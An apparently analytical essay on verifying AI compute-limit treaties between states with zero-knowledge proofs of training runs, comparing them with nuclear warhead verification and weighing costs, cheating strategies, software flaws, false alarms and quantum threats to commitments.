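One false step can defeat the purpose of the checks. A state could train a stronger model in secret and swap its weights into the declared run between one step and the next. Every other step would follow the specification. An auditor who checked 1,000 steps would have a 99 percent chance of missing the swap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a single targeted step is hard to catch, and suggest that a later version could use recursive proofs to cover every step. This would bring back much of the computation that sampling avoids.

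A defence that needs less computation would be to check the updates of a few random weights at every step. If the laboratory swaps the whole model, nearly every weight breaks the update rule, so checking a few is enough to detect the swap. The laboratory couldn't explain the jump with a false gradient, because the Adam optimiser limits how far a weight can move in one step. By the paper's figures, checking one update should take roughly 10,000 constraints, mostly for Merkle paths. Checking one weight in each of 100,000 steps would then take about a billion constraints. At the assumed speed, 1,024 chips would prove these in about a second, not counting the fixed work of starting each proof.

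The laboratory could respond by using false gradients in many steps to move the weights gradually towards those of the secret model. If it falsified 1,000 steps, the auditor's 1,000 full checks would almost certainly include at least one of them, but if it falsified only 100, it would have a 37 percent chance of escaping detection. Taps on the data centre's external links would help, because a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and its arrival would show up in the record of incoming traffic.

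### What the checks would cost

One entry of the query matrix in Llama 3.1 405B is a sum of 16,384 products. At 90 constraints each, proving it takes about 1.5 million constraints, and proving 4,605 entries takes about 6.8 billion. Including the two matrix products that backpropagation adds, the total is 14.4 billion. All the sampled operations in one layer take about 2.1 × 10^11 constraints, and the model has 126 layers:

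126 × 2.1 × 10^11 ≈ 2.6 × 10^13 constraints

At the assumed speed of 10^9 constraints per second on 1,024 chips, a proof of a full step would take about seven hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $14,000. It would be far too expensive to do this for every step, so the researchers combine a few full-step proofs with many smaller ones:

| What the laboratory proves | Time on 1,024 chips | Cost of one proof | Number of proofs | Total cost |
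|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or about 0.3 percent of a $100 million training budget. The ten full-step proofs would catch a substantial error that recurs in every step, whichever layer it is in. But if only 1 percent of the steps were false, ten proofs would miss them all about 90 percent of the time. The 10,000 small proofs would catch these false steps if most of the operations in them were false. A laboratory that altered a single layer in a few steps would probably go undetected.

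For stronger protection against arbitrary cheating, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs, which would cost $7 million to $14 million. Including the slowdown in training, verification would then add 9 to 24 percent to the cost of the run. They think this added cost has to stay below 10 percent.

The estimate for a full step also assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens, while a frontier run may use 16 million per step, almost 8,000 times as many. Each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, so proving one entry at that size would take about 1.4 billion constraints. By the paper's method, a full-step proof would then cost more than 200 times as much, or about $3 million. The auditor could instead check one randomly chosen group of 2,048 tokens, but the laboratory would also have to prove that the contributions of all the groups add up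 to the gradient it used, and the estimate doesn't include that proof.

The estimate also appears to leave out some of the hashing. To check one entry of the query matrix, the proof has to show that 32,768 inputs and weights belong to the committed matrices, which means hashing all of them. The estimate includes only the Merkle paths above them. If each hash covered eight numbers, the missing work would add about 300,000 constraints per entry, a fifth as many as the arithmetic requires.

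Most of the other figures are also estimates, and the only ones that come from a full training step are for determinism:

| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
| Slowdown from computing Merkle roots | 0.5 to 1.5% | An estimate for an optimised program; a simpler one adds 1.6 to 3.3% |
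| Constraints for one multiplication and addition | 90 | An estimate, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed per chip | 1 million constraints per second | An assumption that the researchers say may be optimistic |
| Time for a full-step proof | 7 hours | Calculated from the two figures above it |

Spot checks could save even more if laboratories trained with whole numbers. A run on 15 to 16 trillion tokens has about a million steps of 16 million tokens, so a $100 million run costs about $100 per step. If someone extended FlashProve to training at its present overhead of 72 to 94 times, proving every operation in one step would cost about $7,000 to $9,000, compared with $14,000 for a sample of entries from 2,048 tokens in floating-point arithmetic. Proving 1,000 complete steps would cost $7 million to $9 million. The auditor would detect any wrong entry in those steps but could still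 miss a false step that it didn't select. The main obstacle is that laboratories don't train frontier models with whole numbers.

### Models and clusters the design leaves out

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models in a single data centre, which is a serious limitation in 2026. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick are all mixture-of-experts models, and laboratories use reinforcement learning to improve models after pre-training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that frontier capability increasingly depends on both techniques.

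A dense model's specification determines every operation in advance, but in a mixture-of-experts model the router chooses the experts at run time, so the laboratory would also have to commit to these choices and prove that each chosen expert had a high enough score. The choices also change how the data sent between chips is arranged, which makes it harder to match the tap's record. As with FlashProve, the amount of proving would depend mainly on the parameters in use, about 32 billion of Kimi K2's trillion.

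In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and learns from their scores. The laboratory can't commit to this training data beforehand because it doesn't exist yet. Instead, the laboratory would have to commit to the random seeds used to generate the answers, then prove that the model produced them and that the scores were right. If another model gives the scores, the laboratory would have to prove how it trained that model too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where an ordinary program can check the answers. Until someone extends the design to cover reinforcement learning, a state could prove that its pre-training stayed under a limit and then use as much computing as it liked for it.

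When a training run is spread over several data centres, the auditor needs taps on the links between them, and different organisations may control different parts of the network. The auditor would have to combine records from taps whose clocks differ slightly and decide what to do if a tap failed.

Traffic inside a server is harder to check because the taps can't capture it. Laboratories often split each matrix among the eight chips in a server, which exchange partial results over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Nvidia's newer systems connect 72 chips in a rack this way, so the taps miss even more traffic. These short links use copper, and a glass splitter works only on optical fibre. Cankaya thinks tapping copper would require chip makers' cooperation and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the AI chips could hash this traffic using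 their built-in security features. However, current chips lack the necessary interface and speed, and a rival would have to trust the company that made them.

### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

zkDL and Kaizen both gave zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation for networks with about 10 million parameters. VeriLoRA proved backward passes through language models with up to 13 billion parameters, although it updated only a small set of added weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' claim that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a network with a million or more parameters therefore isn't true without qualification.

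All three systems work with whole numbers, so they are consistent with a narrower claim that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make in the detailed list of open problems, that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic chips use. The researchers want to start with a language model of at least a million parameters and prove gradients that match the chip's results exactly. They consider this the riskiest part of the project and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

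Computing a gradient takes the same basic arithmetic as a forward pass, because each entry is also a sum of products. Attention is likely to be harder, because the proof has to reproduce a long series of roundings in exactly the order the chip used, with no stored intermediate results to compare against. Cankaya has reproduced a chip's forward pass exactly in ordinary software, but describes doing so inside a zero-knowledge proof as an open and intricate problem. Cankaya's plan is to rerun the samples on secure computers and to use zero-knowledge proofs only if they mature.

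### A prototype by 2029?

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They expect special chips for verification to take six to ten years. The timetable depends mainly on three of the 13 open problems they list: proving backpropagation, making attention deterministic without slowing it down much, and matching the tap's record to the laboratory's.

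Achanta's FoldAttention may already have solved the problem with attention. The target is a slowdown of less than 5 percent for texts of at least 8,000 tokens, and FoldAttention stayed within that margin in its tests on a single chip. Matching the records is difficult because the messages between servers often contain partial sums instead of finished results, and Nvidia's communication software arranges the data differently depending on its settings. A laboratory could use a modified version of the software with a fixed arrangement, but someone would have to update it whenever Nvidia changed the original. The laboratory could also add a small program that gives the tap a copy of each message in a standard format, or persuade Nvidia to support one.

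A co-author of the design has since sought about $8,000 a month, for four to twelve months, to develop cheaper protocols and look for attacks on them. The funding request, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), makes compute limits for pre-training the first goal. The applicant thinks the project is most likely to fail by finding only protocols that are either too expensive or possible for a cheater to defeat. In that case, the project would work out how much robustness is possible at each level of spending, and might prove that some combinations of low cost and high security are impossible.

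## What does a valid proof leave unproved between rival states?

A valid proof shows that the computation a state chose to declare satisfied the agreed equations. A rival still has to find out whether the state has other computers, whether its armed forces use the committed model, and whether the equations match what the treaty was meant to limit. The rival also has to trust the proof software and decide how to react when an honest state's proof fails. Nuclear weapons researchers met several of these problems when they designed a zero-knowledge test for warheads.

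### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

Inspectors who watch a state dismantle warheads need to know that the objects are real, but the state can't let them see the design. In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing each object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine (*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*). They developed the idea further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

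The test sends neutrons through an object to an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same agreed total, *N*<sub>max</sub>:

starting count = *N*<sub>max</sub> − count expected from the template

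Suppose *N*<sub>max</sub> is 1,200. If the template lets 500 neutrons through to one detector and 900 to another, the detectors start at counts of 700 and 300. A genuine warhead brings both to about 1,200, so the inspector sees the same number everywhere, apart from random variation of about 35, and learns nothing about the design. If someone has removed material and 620 neutrons reach the first detector instead of 500, its total is 1,320, well outside the normal variation.

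A cheating host could prepare starting counts that fit a fake. The host therefore has to bring several prepared detector arrays, and the inspector decides at the last moment which array to use with which object. With one template, one fake and two arrays, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the inspector pairs each array with the object it was prepared for. After ten rounds, the chance of escaping detection is about 1 in 1,000.

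In an experiment published in 2016, physicists at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory tested the method on aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. An arrangement identical to the template gave a flat result. The test clearly rejected three altered arrangements, but a fourth, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was borderline and needed more measurements.

Even a perfect version of this test covers only the objects the host brings out. An inspector could confirm every one and still not know how many warheads the host had left in a bunker.

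### Is the committed model the one in use?

The test also depends on a genuine template. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), a panel examining the protocol at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, noted that all the objects could match one another perfectly and still be no different from an empty container. Someone has to authenticate the template by other means and then guard it for as long as the inspections continue.

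Proofs of inference can show that a million replies came from one model whose weights a state has committed to, but not that the state's armed forces use this model. The state could commit to a weak model, prove many true things about it, and give its analysts a stronger one.

Marleau and colleagues suggest letting the inspector choose several warheads at random from a large missile field and test whether they match, since a state would be unlikely to put fakes on most of its missiles. A rival can check a commercial AI service in a similar way by buying access, sending its own requests and asking for proofs of the replies. A company with millions of paying customers has good reason not to give them a decoy model. But the rival can't be a customer of a military system, and the state itself would supply the record of requests.

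A military copy of a model also needs very little hardware. In Anthropic's FlashProve tests, the 400-billion-parameter Maverick ran on eight H100 chips, which fit in one server. Baker and colleagues' verification framework covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. At that scale, a rival could hope to check what runs in a state's large data centres, but not what runs on a single server in a military headquarters. States would do better to agree on limits to training and mass deployment than to promise that no forbidden model is in use anywhere.

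### Undeclared compute

A state that has declared all its large data centres and accounted for their use can run a forbidden model on a large scale only on hidden chips. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared compute as a separate problem. The verifier has to account for everything that known data centres do and establish that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

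The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, a 2014 study by a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, expresses the corresponding problem for warheads as an equation. Applied to AI chips, it becomes

total now = (declared at the start − retired since) + undeclared at the start + secretly acquired since

Proofs about AI workloads cover only the chips a state declares. Suppose a state declares a million chips and proves that all their work followed the rules. If it also has 16,384 hidden H100s, the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, it could train another model of that size in a few months without invalidating any of those proofs.

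This has happened with nuclear inspections. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards concentrated on declared facilities, especially before the 1990s, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. All the weapons programmes involved were discovered or ended before producing a weapon. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) calls possible clandestine activities the largest challenge for nuclear monitoring.

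Proofs make cheating harder, even though they can't rule it out. To cheat, a state that can't break the rules in its declared data centres has to build and staff secret ones, which inspections, chip tracking or intelligence may reveal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes a similar argument for monitoring declared warheads, and adds that false declarations become harder to maintain as inspectors collect more records. Iran, for example, had to revise its account of its nuclear programme several times after the IAEA found evidence contradicting its account in inspection results, intelligence from member states, and a dissertation and a journal article about undeclared experiments.

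Zero-knowledge proofs hide details that inspectors need to find contradictions. A rival that learns only that a training run stayed under its limit can't check that claim against an electricity bill or a delivery of chips. The two states could reduce this problem by committing to detailed records and opening a few entries on request.

Neil Perry and Daniil Zhukov have designed such a system for warheads, described in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025). Each warhead has a "passport", and every movement or repair adds a new commitment to it. A zkSNARK shows that the entry follows the treaty's rules, for instance that a trip to a missile at certain US bases took no more than six hours. The other side can periodically ask to see selected entries and compare them with what it already knows.

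These proofs still only verify claims about a database. Perry and Zhukov argue that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep their warhead databases accurate, because false records could cause them to lose track of a weapon, and satellites might expose contradictions. They expect their system to complement on-site inspections. The incentive to keep accurate records is weaker for AI chips, since losing track of a few hundred chips is far less dangerous than losing a warhead.

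### When the statement misses the treaty's aim

Negotiators tend to set limits on things they can check. The 1991 START I treaty counted strategic warheads by the missiles and bombers that carried them, because inspectors could see the missiles and bombers. Such treaties didn't cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which the US government estimates Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. Much of the danger therefore remained even with perfect compliance.

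A limit on pre-training compute has the same effect if it leaves out reinforcement learning. With a limit of 10^25 FLOPs, a laboratory could use 9 × 10^24 for pre-training and another 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Its proof would be valid, although training the model took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOPs in total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to make it possible to prove that a run included no reinforcement learning, but even that proof wouldn't prevent anyone from starting a separate reinforcement learning run with the finished weights.

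Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is harder to count. Suppose a laboratory has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of text and trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. By the usual rule of thumb, the training takes

6 × 30 billion × 1 trillion = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOPs

and writing the text takes about 8 × 10^23 more. Together, they come to about a tenth of the limit. But the smaller model also benefits from the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs that went into training the larger one.

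The treaty could instead limit the total compute behind a model, including the compute used to train any model that helped to train it. This works only if the laboratory declares all of those models. A commitment to a dataset fixes the text but contains no evidence of who or what wrote it, so a laboratory could present a secret model's outputs as ordinary documents.

A cheater can also learn from any fixed threshold what it can do without being caught. Glaser and colleagues make this criticism of tests that check only agreed properties of a warhead, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Comparing an object with a template is stricter, but it requires an approved template, and every new AI model is different. The states would probably need several overlapping rules, for instance on total compute and on dangerous abilities, and a procedure for updating them as training methods change.

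### Flaws in the proof software

Even if a proof system is mathematically sound, the software a state relies on to run it can have flaws. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security flaws in zkSNARKs, found that the most common flaw in circuits is a missing constraint. For example, a programmer writing a circuit to prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with a remainder of 2 might forget the range check on the remainder. The circuit would then also accept 2 with a remainder of 7. Honest proofs would still pass, so ordinary use wouldn't reveal the mistake.

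Experienced teams also make such mistakes. In *Arguzz*, Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) tested six zkVMs with an automated tool and found eleven bugs in three of them. One bug, in RISC Zero, earned a $50,000 reward even though auditors had already examined the software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use RISC Zero as their reference zkVM, though their design would also work with others. In *Unfaithful claims* (March 2026), the security company OtterSec described how it had got six proof systems to accept false statements.

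A sound proof system can also fail because someone sets it up incorrectly. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) reports that FoomCash, a cryptocurrency lottery, lost $2.26 million because its developers left out a step when they configured the verifier. FoomCash could see that its money was gone, but a forged proof about a training run would cause no visible loss, so the deceived state might never find out.

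Rival states also have a reason to keep quiet about bugs. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a treaty's verifier could save it for later use, whereas a company will usually fix a flaw it finds in its own verifier. Both states should therefore be able to publish the software and pay outsiders to attack it.

Neither state would want to rely on software the other had written. Each could write its own verifier from a public specification, and they could accept a proof only if both programs did. This would catch most programming errors in the verifiers, but not a constraint missing from the shared circuit. The circuit therefore needs the closest review, and formal verification of the kind Anthropic used for FlashProve would help. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also require reviewers to check a separate arithmetic circuit for each type of AI chip. Nobody yet knows how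 many tests are enough to show that such a circuit matches the chip.

States may even distrust each other's cryptographic standards. Perry and Zhukov combine an American hash function, SHA-256, with one from a Russian standard, so that their commitments stay secure as long as either function does. This makes the proofs much larger, because the prover has to compute every hash twice, and SHA-256 alone takes far more constraints than Poseidon. The extra computation is practical for a few thousand warheads but would be much harder to manage in a proof of training, which has to open enormous numbers of items.

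Proof software has one important advantage over nuclear measuring equipment, which is that the inspecting state runs the zero-knowledge proof verifier on its own computers. A warhead detector usually stays with the host, who could tamper with it, and as of 2014 no inspectors had managed to authenticate a device with a built-in information barrier after it had examined a classified object. In an AI verification system, only the physical parts, such as the network taps, have this problem.

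### What a rival still learns

Zero knowledge protects the secret inputs to a proof but not the information published around it. In the training design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the number of published Merkle roots reveals the number of layers, and official filings or the amount of storage can indicate the model's scale. The researchers consider this acceptable because developers already disclose such facts to regulators, but a state might be much less willing to share them with a rival.

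Harmless facts can also reveal a more sensitive one when combined. The rival can work out roughly how much text the laboratory used for training from the public running total and an estimate of the number of parameters. If the laboratory publishes an entry after every step, the rival can follow the pace of training and see when it stops. The laboratory could avoid much of this by publishing entries in batches, keeping the total secret, and proving only that it is below the limit.

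A failed test reveals more secret information than a successful one. In the warhead test, a slightly misplaced object leaves visible edges in the detector counts, and Marleau and colleagues warn that small errors over many inspections could add up to reveal the design. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see all the starting counts and could work out the picture those counts were meant to hide.

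A digital proof doesn't leak in this gradual way if the software works, because the prover uses new random numbers for each proof. But a state that can't prove its model scored below a limit has probably revealed that the score was above it. If the proof failed because of a technical fault, the state may have to show the rival some of its secret data to clear itself.

### Honest failures

Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would happen roughly 100 to 1,000 times in a training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B. They assume the run takes about 10 million chip-hours, but at a typical training speed for an H100 it would take closer to 26 million, so the number of errors could be more than twice as high. They take their error rates from two 2021 papers on faulty processors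 in large data centres, and the rates for current AI chips could be quite different.

The table below shows how often an honest laboratory would fail at least one full-step proof in a run of 100,000 steps, if each error occurred in a different step.

| Number of full-step proofs | With 100 errors in the run | With 1,000 errors in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

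More thorough checking therefore produces more false alarms. The problem gets worse if the laboratory saves its weights only occasionally and has to recalculate the steps in between. If the run had 100 errors and the laboratory saved a copy every 1,000 steps, more than a third of all steps would either be corrupted or have the wrong weights when rerun. Saving the weights from every step would avoid this but take 81 petabytes of storage. The laboratory could instead keep every step's weights for a short period and delete them after the auditor has checked that period.

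How a government interprets a failed proof depends heavily on how likely it already thought cheating was. Suppose a set of ten proofs has a 10 percent chance of including a failure if the laboratory is honest and a 70 percent chance if it is cheating. After a failure, a government that put the chance of cheating at 5 percent should raise its estimate to 27 percent, and a more hostile government that started at 50 percent should raise its estimate to 88 percent. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same evidence, but only the more hostile government is likely to conclude that the treaty has collapsed.

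Marleau and colleagues suggest that a host state might deliberately fail a test as a threat or to keep a rival uncertain. They recall that Saddam Hussein wanted neighbouring countries to believe that Iraq had nuclear weapons.

The two sides could agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate. With 1,000 errors in the run and 1,000 full-step proofs, an honest laboratory would fail about ten proofs. If the limit were 20 failures, the laboratory would exceed it less than once in 500 runs. But a laboratory that had also falsified 1,000 steps would stay within the limit more than half the time.

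Better knowledge of how chips fail would allow a stricter rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect natural errors to occur at random or to accompany known faults, such as overheating or a defective row of memory, while deliberate changes would show more of a pattern. They list a reliable test for this difference as an open problem. The states would also need somewhere to discuss unexplained results before accusing each other. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends such a forum for warhead inspections, because honest human mistakes and instrument errors happen there too.

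False alarms matter least when the auditor is checking a compute limit. A laboratory that trained on twice as much data as it had declared would fail about half of the auditor's random checks on the training data, while silent errors would affect at most 1 percent of steps. The auditor could ignore a few failures and still easily distinguish undeclared training from silent errors.

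## Can the proof be made years after the training run?

A laboratory can prove some claims years later, provided that it published commitments during the run and kept the data behind them. In a crisis or a war, a state is unlikely to trust a rival's inspectors in its data centres, but it can still publish a commitment as a 32-byte hash, which gives the rival no usable information. It can then provide the proof when relations improve.

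Researchers have proposed the same approach for nuclear weapons. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, consider the possible denuclearisation of North Korea. A state may refuse to list its military sites because the list would help an attacker, so they propose that it commit to a complete list at the outset and reveal the entries in stages as diplomacy progresses, while inspectors check each one. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had suggested that states commit early to their warhead numbers, because most were reluctant to declare them.

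The list of commitments has to be complete from the start. A state that can publish as many commitments as it likes could commit to several versions of its history and later open the most convenient one. For AI, the two sides could agree to publish one Merkle root per day, with exactly one entry for each declared chip and hour, even if the chip was idle. A daily root would also hide when training took place.

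The proof may also take less computation if the laboratory waits, though proofs of training may not improve as quickly as proofs of inference did between zkLLM and FlashProve. The laboratory doesn't have to choose a proof system in advance, because any later system that can prove the hash function can open the old commitments.

A late proof can't stop a violation. If a state exceeds a compute limit in 2027 and its rival finds out in 2035, the model will have been in use for years. Delayed proofs are therefore better for establishing what each side did before a treaty than for enforcing a current limit.

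### Which claims can wait?

| Claim | Can the proof wait? | What has to happen at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model scores below a limit on a test | Yes | The state commits to the weights |
| The committed dataset contains few texts of a certain kind | Yes | The state commits to the dataset |
| Randomly chosen training steps followed the specification | Yes, if the laboratory can recreate them | The laboratory publishes its record of each step |
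| The declared cluster did the training, with no extra steps | Only in part | A network tap records the traffic |
| No other chips trained a forbidden model | No | Inspectors or intelligence agencies look for hidden chips |

Tests of finished models are the easiest to delay. The rival can write the test questions years after the training run, when it knows more about which abilities are dangerous. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for claims about such tests after a run, and their step proofs can also use archived weights.

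The network tap has to be in place during training. Without it, a laboratory could train a forbidden model, then train a smaller, legal one on the same chips and publish only the record of the legal run. Every later proof about that run would be valid. The states could install a tap before a crisis and let it store hashes until inspectors returned, but the host would have years to tamper with it.

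*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests storing the evidence on the chips. At random times, each chip would hash its share of the weights and save the hash in memory that only the chip's built-in software can write to. Inspectors could later examine a random sample of chips, and most physical tampering would leave visible traces. The chips would need suitable security features and would have to survive until the inspection.

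### Storing the run

The public record is small enough for a rival to keep on a memory stick. Storing six 32-byte roots for each of Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers takes about 24 kilobytes per step, or 24 gigabytes for a million steps.

The laboratory has to store far more. One copy of the weights in BF16 takes up 810 gigabytes, so copies from 100 steps take up 81 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping 100 steps at a time, at about $50,000 a year. Keeping every step of a million-step run would take 810 petabytes and, at the same price, cost $500 million a year, five times as much as the training itself. Slower archive storage would be cheaper, and keeping one copy per 1,000 steps would reduce the weights to 810 terabytes.

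To continue training from a saved copy, the laboratory also needs the optimiser's values, which for Adam are two numbers per weight. If the laboratory stores these and the weights in FP32, each copy takes about 4.9 terabytes, and 1,000 copies take 4.9 petabytes. The training text adds only about 60 terabytes, at four bytes per token.

The fewer copies the laboratory keeps, the more steps it has to replay. If the auditor selects step 5,700 and the nearest earlier copy is from step 5,000, the laboratory has to repeat about 700 steps. The table shows the average cost for a million-step run at $100 per step, if the auditor chooses the steps at random.

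| Copies kept | Weights alone | With optimiser values | Replay for 10 selected steps | Replay for 1,000 selected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 810 petabytes | 4.9 exabytes | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Every 100 steps | 8.1 petabytes | 49 petabytes | $50,000 | $4.8 million |
| Every 1,000 steps | 810 terabytes | 4.9 petabytes | $500,000 | $37 million |
| Every 10,000 steps | 81 terabytes | 490 terabytes | $4.8 million | $90 million |

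Even a laboratory that kept every copy would have to rerun the selected steps to recover the intermediate results. With 16 million tokens per step, those results take up about 270 terabytes for each step, or 270 exabytes for the whole run, so no laboratory would store them all.

The public record doesn't show whether the laboratory still has its archive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore treat missing data as a failed check and don't let the auditor choose another step. The rival could also test the archive occasionally by asking the laboratory to open a few random entries. If 1 percent of the archive were missing, checking a total of 459 random entries would have a 99 percent chance of revealing the loss. In a war, bombing could destroy the data centre that holds the archive, and the rival couldn't easily tell this from deliberate deletion, so the laboratory would need copies in several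 places.

### Choosing the steps early

The laboratory could store much less if it learned soon after each part of the run which steps it would have to prove. For checks made period by period, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the random choice could come from a public beacon, so the rival doesn't have to take part. A public beacon is a source of random numbers that nobody can predict and anyone can check afterwards.

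A state could combine this with delayed proving. After publishing the record for one period, the laboratory would use the next beacon value to find which steps were selected, save their data, and delete the rest. Saving 1,000 steps would take about 4.9 petabytes, as much as keeping a copy every 1,000 steps, but would avoid the $37 million of replay. The rival would have to be sure that the laboratory published the record before the beacon value appeared, so several countries should keep dated copies. The rival also could not check a different step later if new intelligence made it suspicious.

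### When the chips are gone

A replay has to reproduce every bit of the original step, so training must be deterministic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the laboratory to keep the weights and optimiser values, its place in the dataset, the state of every source of randomness, and the exact settings of the programs for matrix products, attention and communication. The specification also names the type of chip.

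A newer chip may give different results for the same calculation. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), earlier experiments found that Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 add products with 24, 25 and 26 bits of precision respectively. The number 16,777,217 needs 25 bits, so a chip that keeps only 24 may record it as 16,777,216. Cankaya gives 26 bits for the A100, perhaps by counting differently. Researchers can settle such questions only while they have working chips to test.

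The simplest solution is to keep some old servers running. At about 26 chip-hours per step, 128 H100s could replay one step in roughly 12 minutes, if the software kept the original order of additions. But with sparse copies, checking 1,000 random steps would require replaying 37 percent of the run, which would take the same chips more than eight years.

Software can also imitate a retired chip. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes programs that reproduce the matrix arithmetic of 11 Nvidia chips, from the V100 to the B200, and reports checking them against real chips with random inputs. A full replay would also have to imitate the chip's exponentials and square roots and the order in which thousands of chips combined their results. It would be slow, because one training step on 16 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 operations. If one processor core could imitate a billion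 operations per second, 100,000 cores would need about four and a half days for that step.

The laboratory can avoid most of this by rerunning the selected steps while it still has the chips and saving the intermediate results the proof needs. Generating the proof later doesn't require the original chips, because the proof's equations include the chips' rounding rules. The two states would have to agree on those rules and test them before the chips disappeared.

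### Could a quantum computer change an old commitment?

A commitment has to stay binding until the state makes the proof. A Pedersen commitment, the kind that zkLLM uses, might not last that long. For a single number *m*, the commitment is

*C* = *mG* + *rH*

where *G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve and *r* is a random number. The commitment is binding because nobody knows which multiple of *G* equals *H*. A large quantum computer could find out. Suppose the answer is 5, and a state committed to *m* = 10 with *r* = 3. Then *C* is (10 + 3 × 5)*G* = 25*G*. Since 20 + 1 × 5 is also 25, the state can now claim that it committed to 20 with *r* = 1. In the same way, it could replace the weights of a dangerous model with those of a harmless one.

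No existing quantum computer can break a common 256-bit elliptic curve, but the estimated requirements have fallen quickly. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate that doing so within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the number below 500,000. The team withheld its circuits and instead published a zero-knowledge proof of their properties, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Quantum computers in 2026 have roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits.

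A state reopening an old commitment doesn't need a fast quantum computer. IonQ, which sells quantum computers, has modelled an attack that would take just under 26 days with 20,000 qubits. That may be too slow to intercept a payment, but it would be fast enough for a state that had waited ten years. The rival might not know that the state had such a computer.

Hash-based commitments should last much longer, even against a quantum computer. A state that committed honestly could open its commitment falsely only by finding a second file that matches the hash it already published. This is much harder than preparing two matching files beforehand. MD5, for example, is a hash function from the early 1990s. Anyone can now produce two files with the same MD5 hash, but nobody knows a practical way to match the hash of a given older file.

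A laboratory that prefers elliptic-curve commitments for its everyday proofs could also publish a SHA-256 hash of the same weights as a precaution, but it would later have to prove that the weights match the hash. For 810 gigabytes of weights, the proof would cover about 12.7 billion hash blocks at 7,500 constraints each. At the speed and prices that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, it would take 1,024 chips about 26 hours and cost roughly $54,000.

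The date of a proof also matters. An elliptic-curve proof that a rival checked in 2027, before anyone had a suitable quantum computer, is still good evidence in 2040, but one first made in 2040 might be worthless. The rival should keep its own dated copies of proofs rather than rely on old elliptic-curve signatures, which a quantum computer could forge.

Other attacks may come from AI. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm against structured lattices, the mathematical basis of several new encryption and signature standards. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group says the algorithm is far from practical for attacking those standards, but expects improvements. The group recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each easy to replace. A state can't replace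 a commitment retroactively, though, so it should use two unrelated hash functions from the start, as Perry and Zhukov do for warheads.

### What old proofs could reveal

A rival can store every proof it receives and study it for decades. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a similar concern from the US National Security Agency, which warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Breaking a file's encryption reveals everything in it, whereas a 32-byte hash is too small to contain 810 gigabytes of weights.

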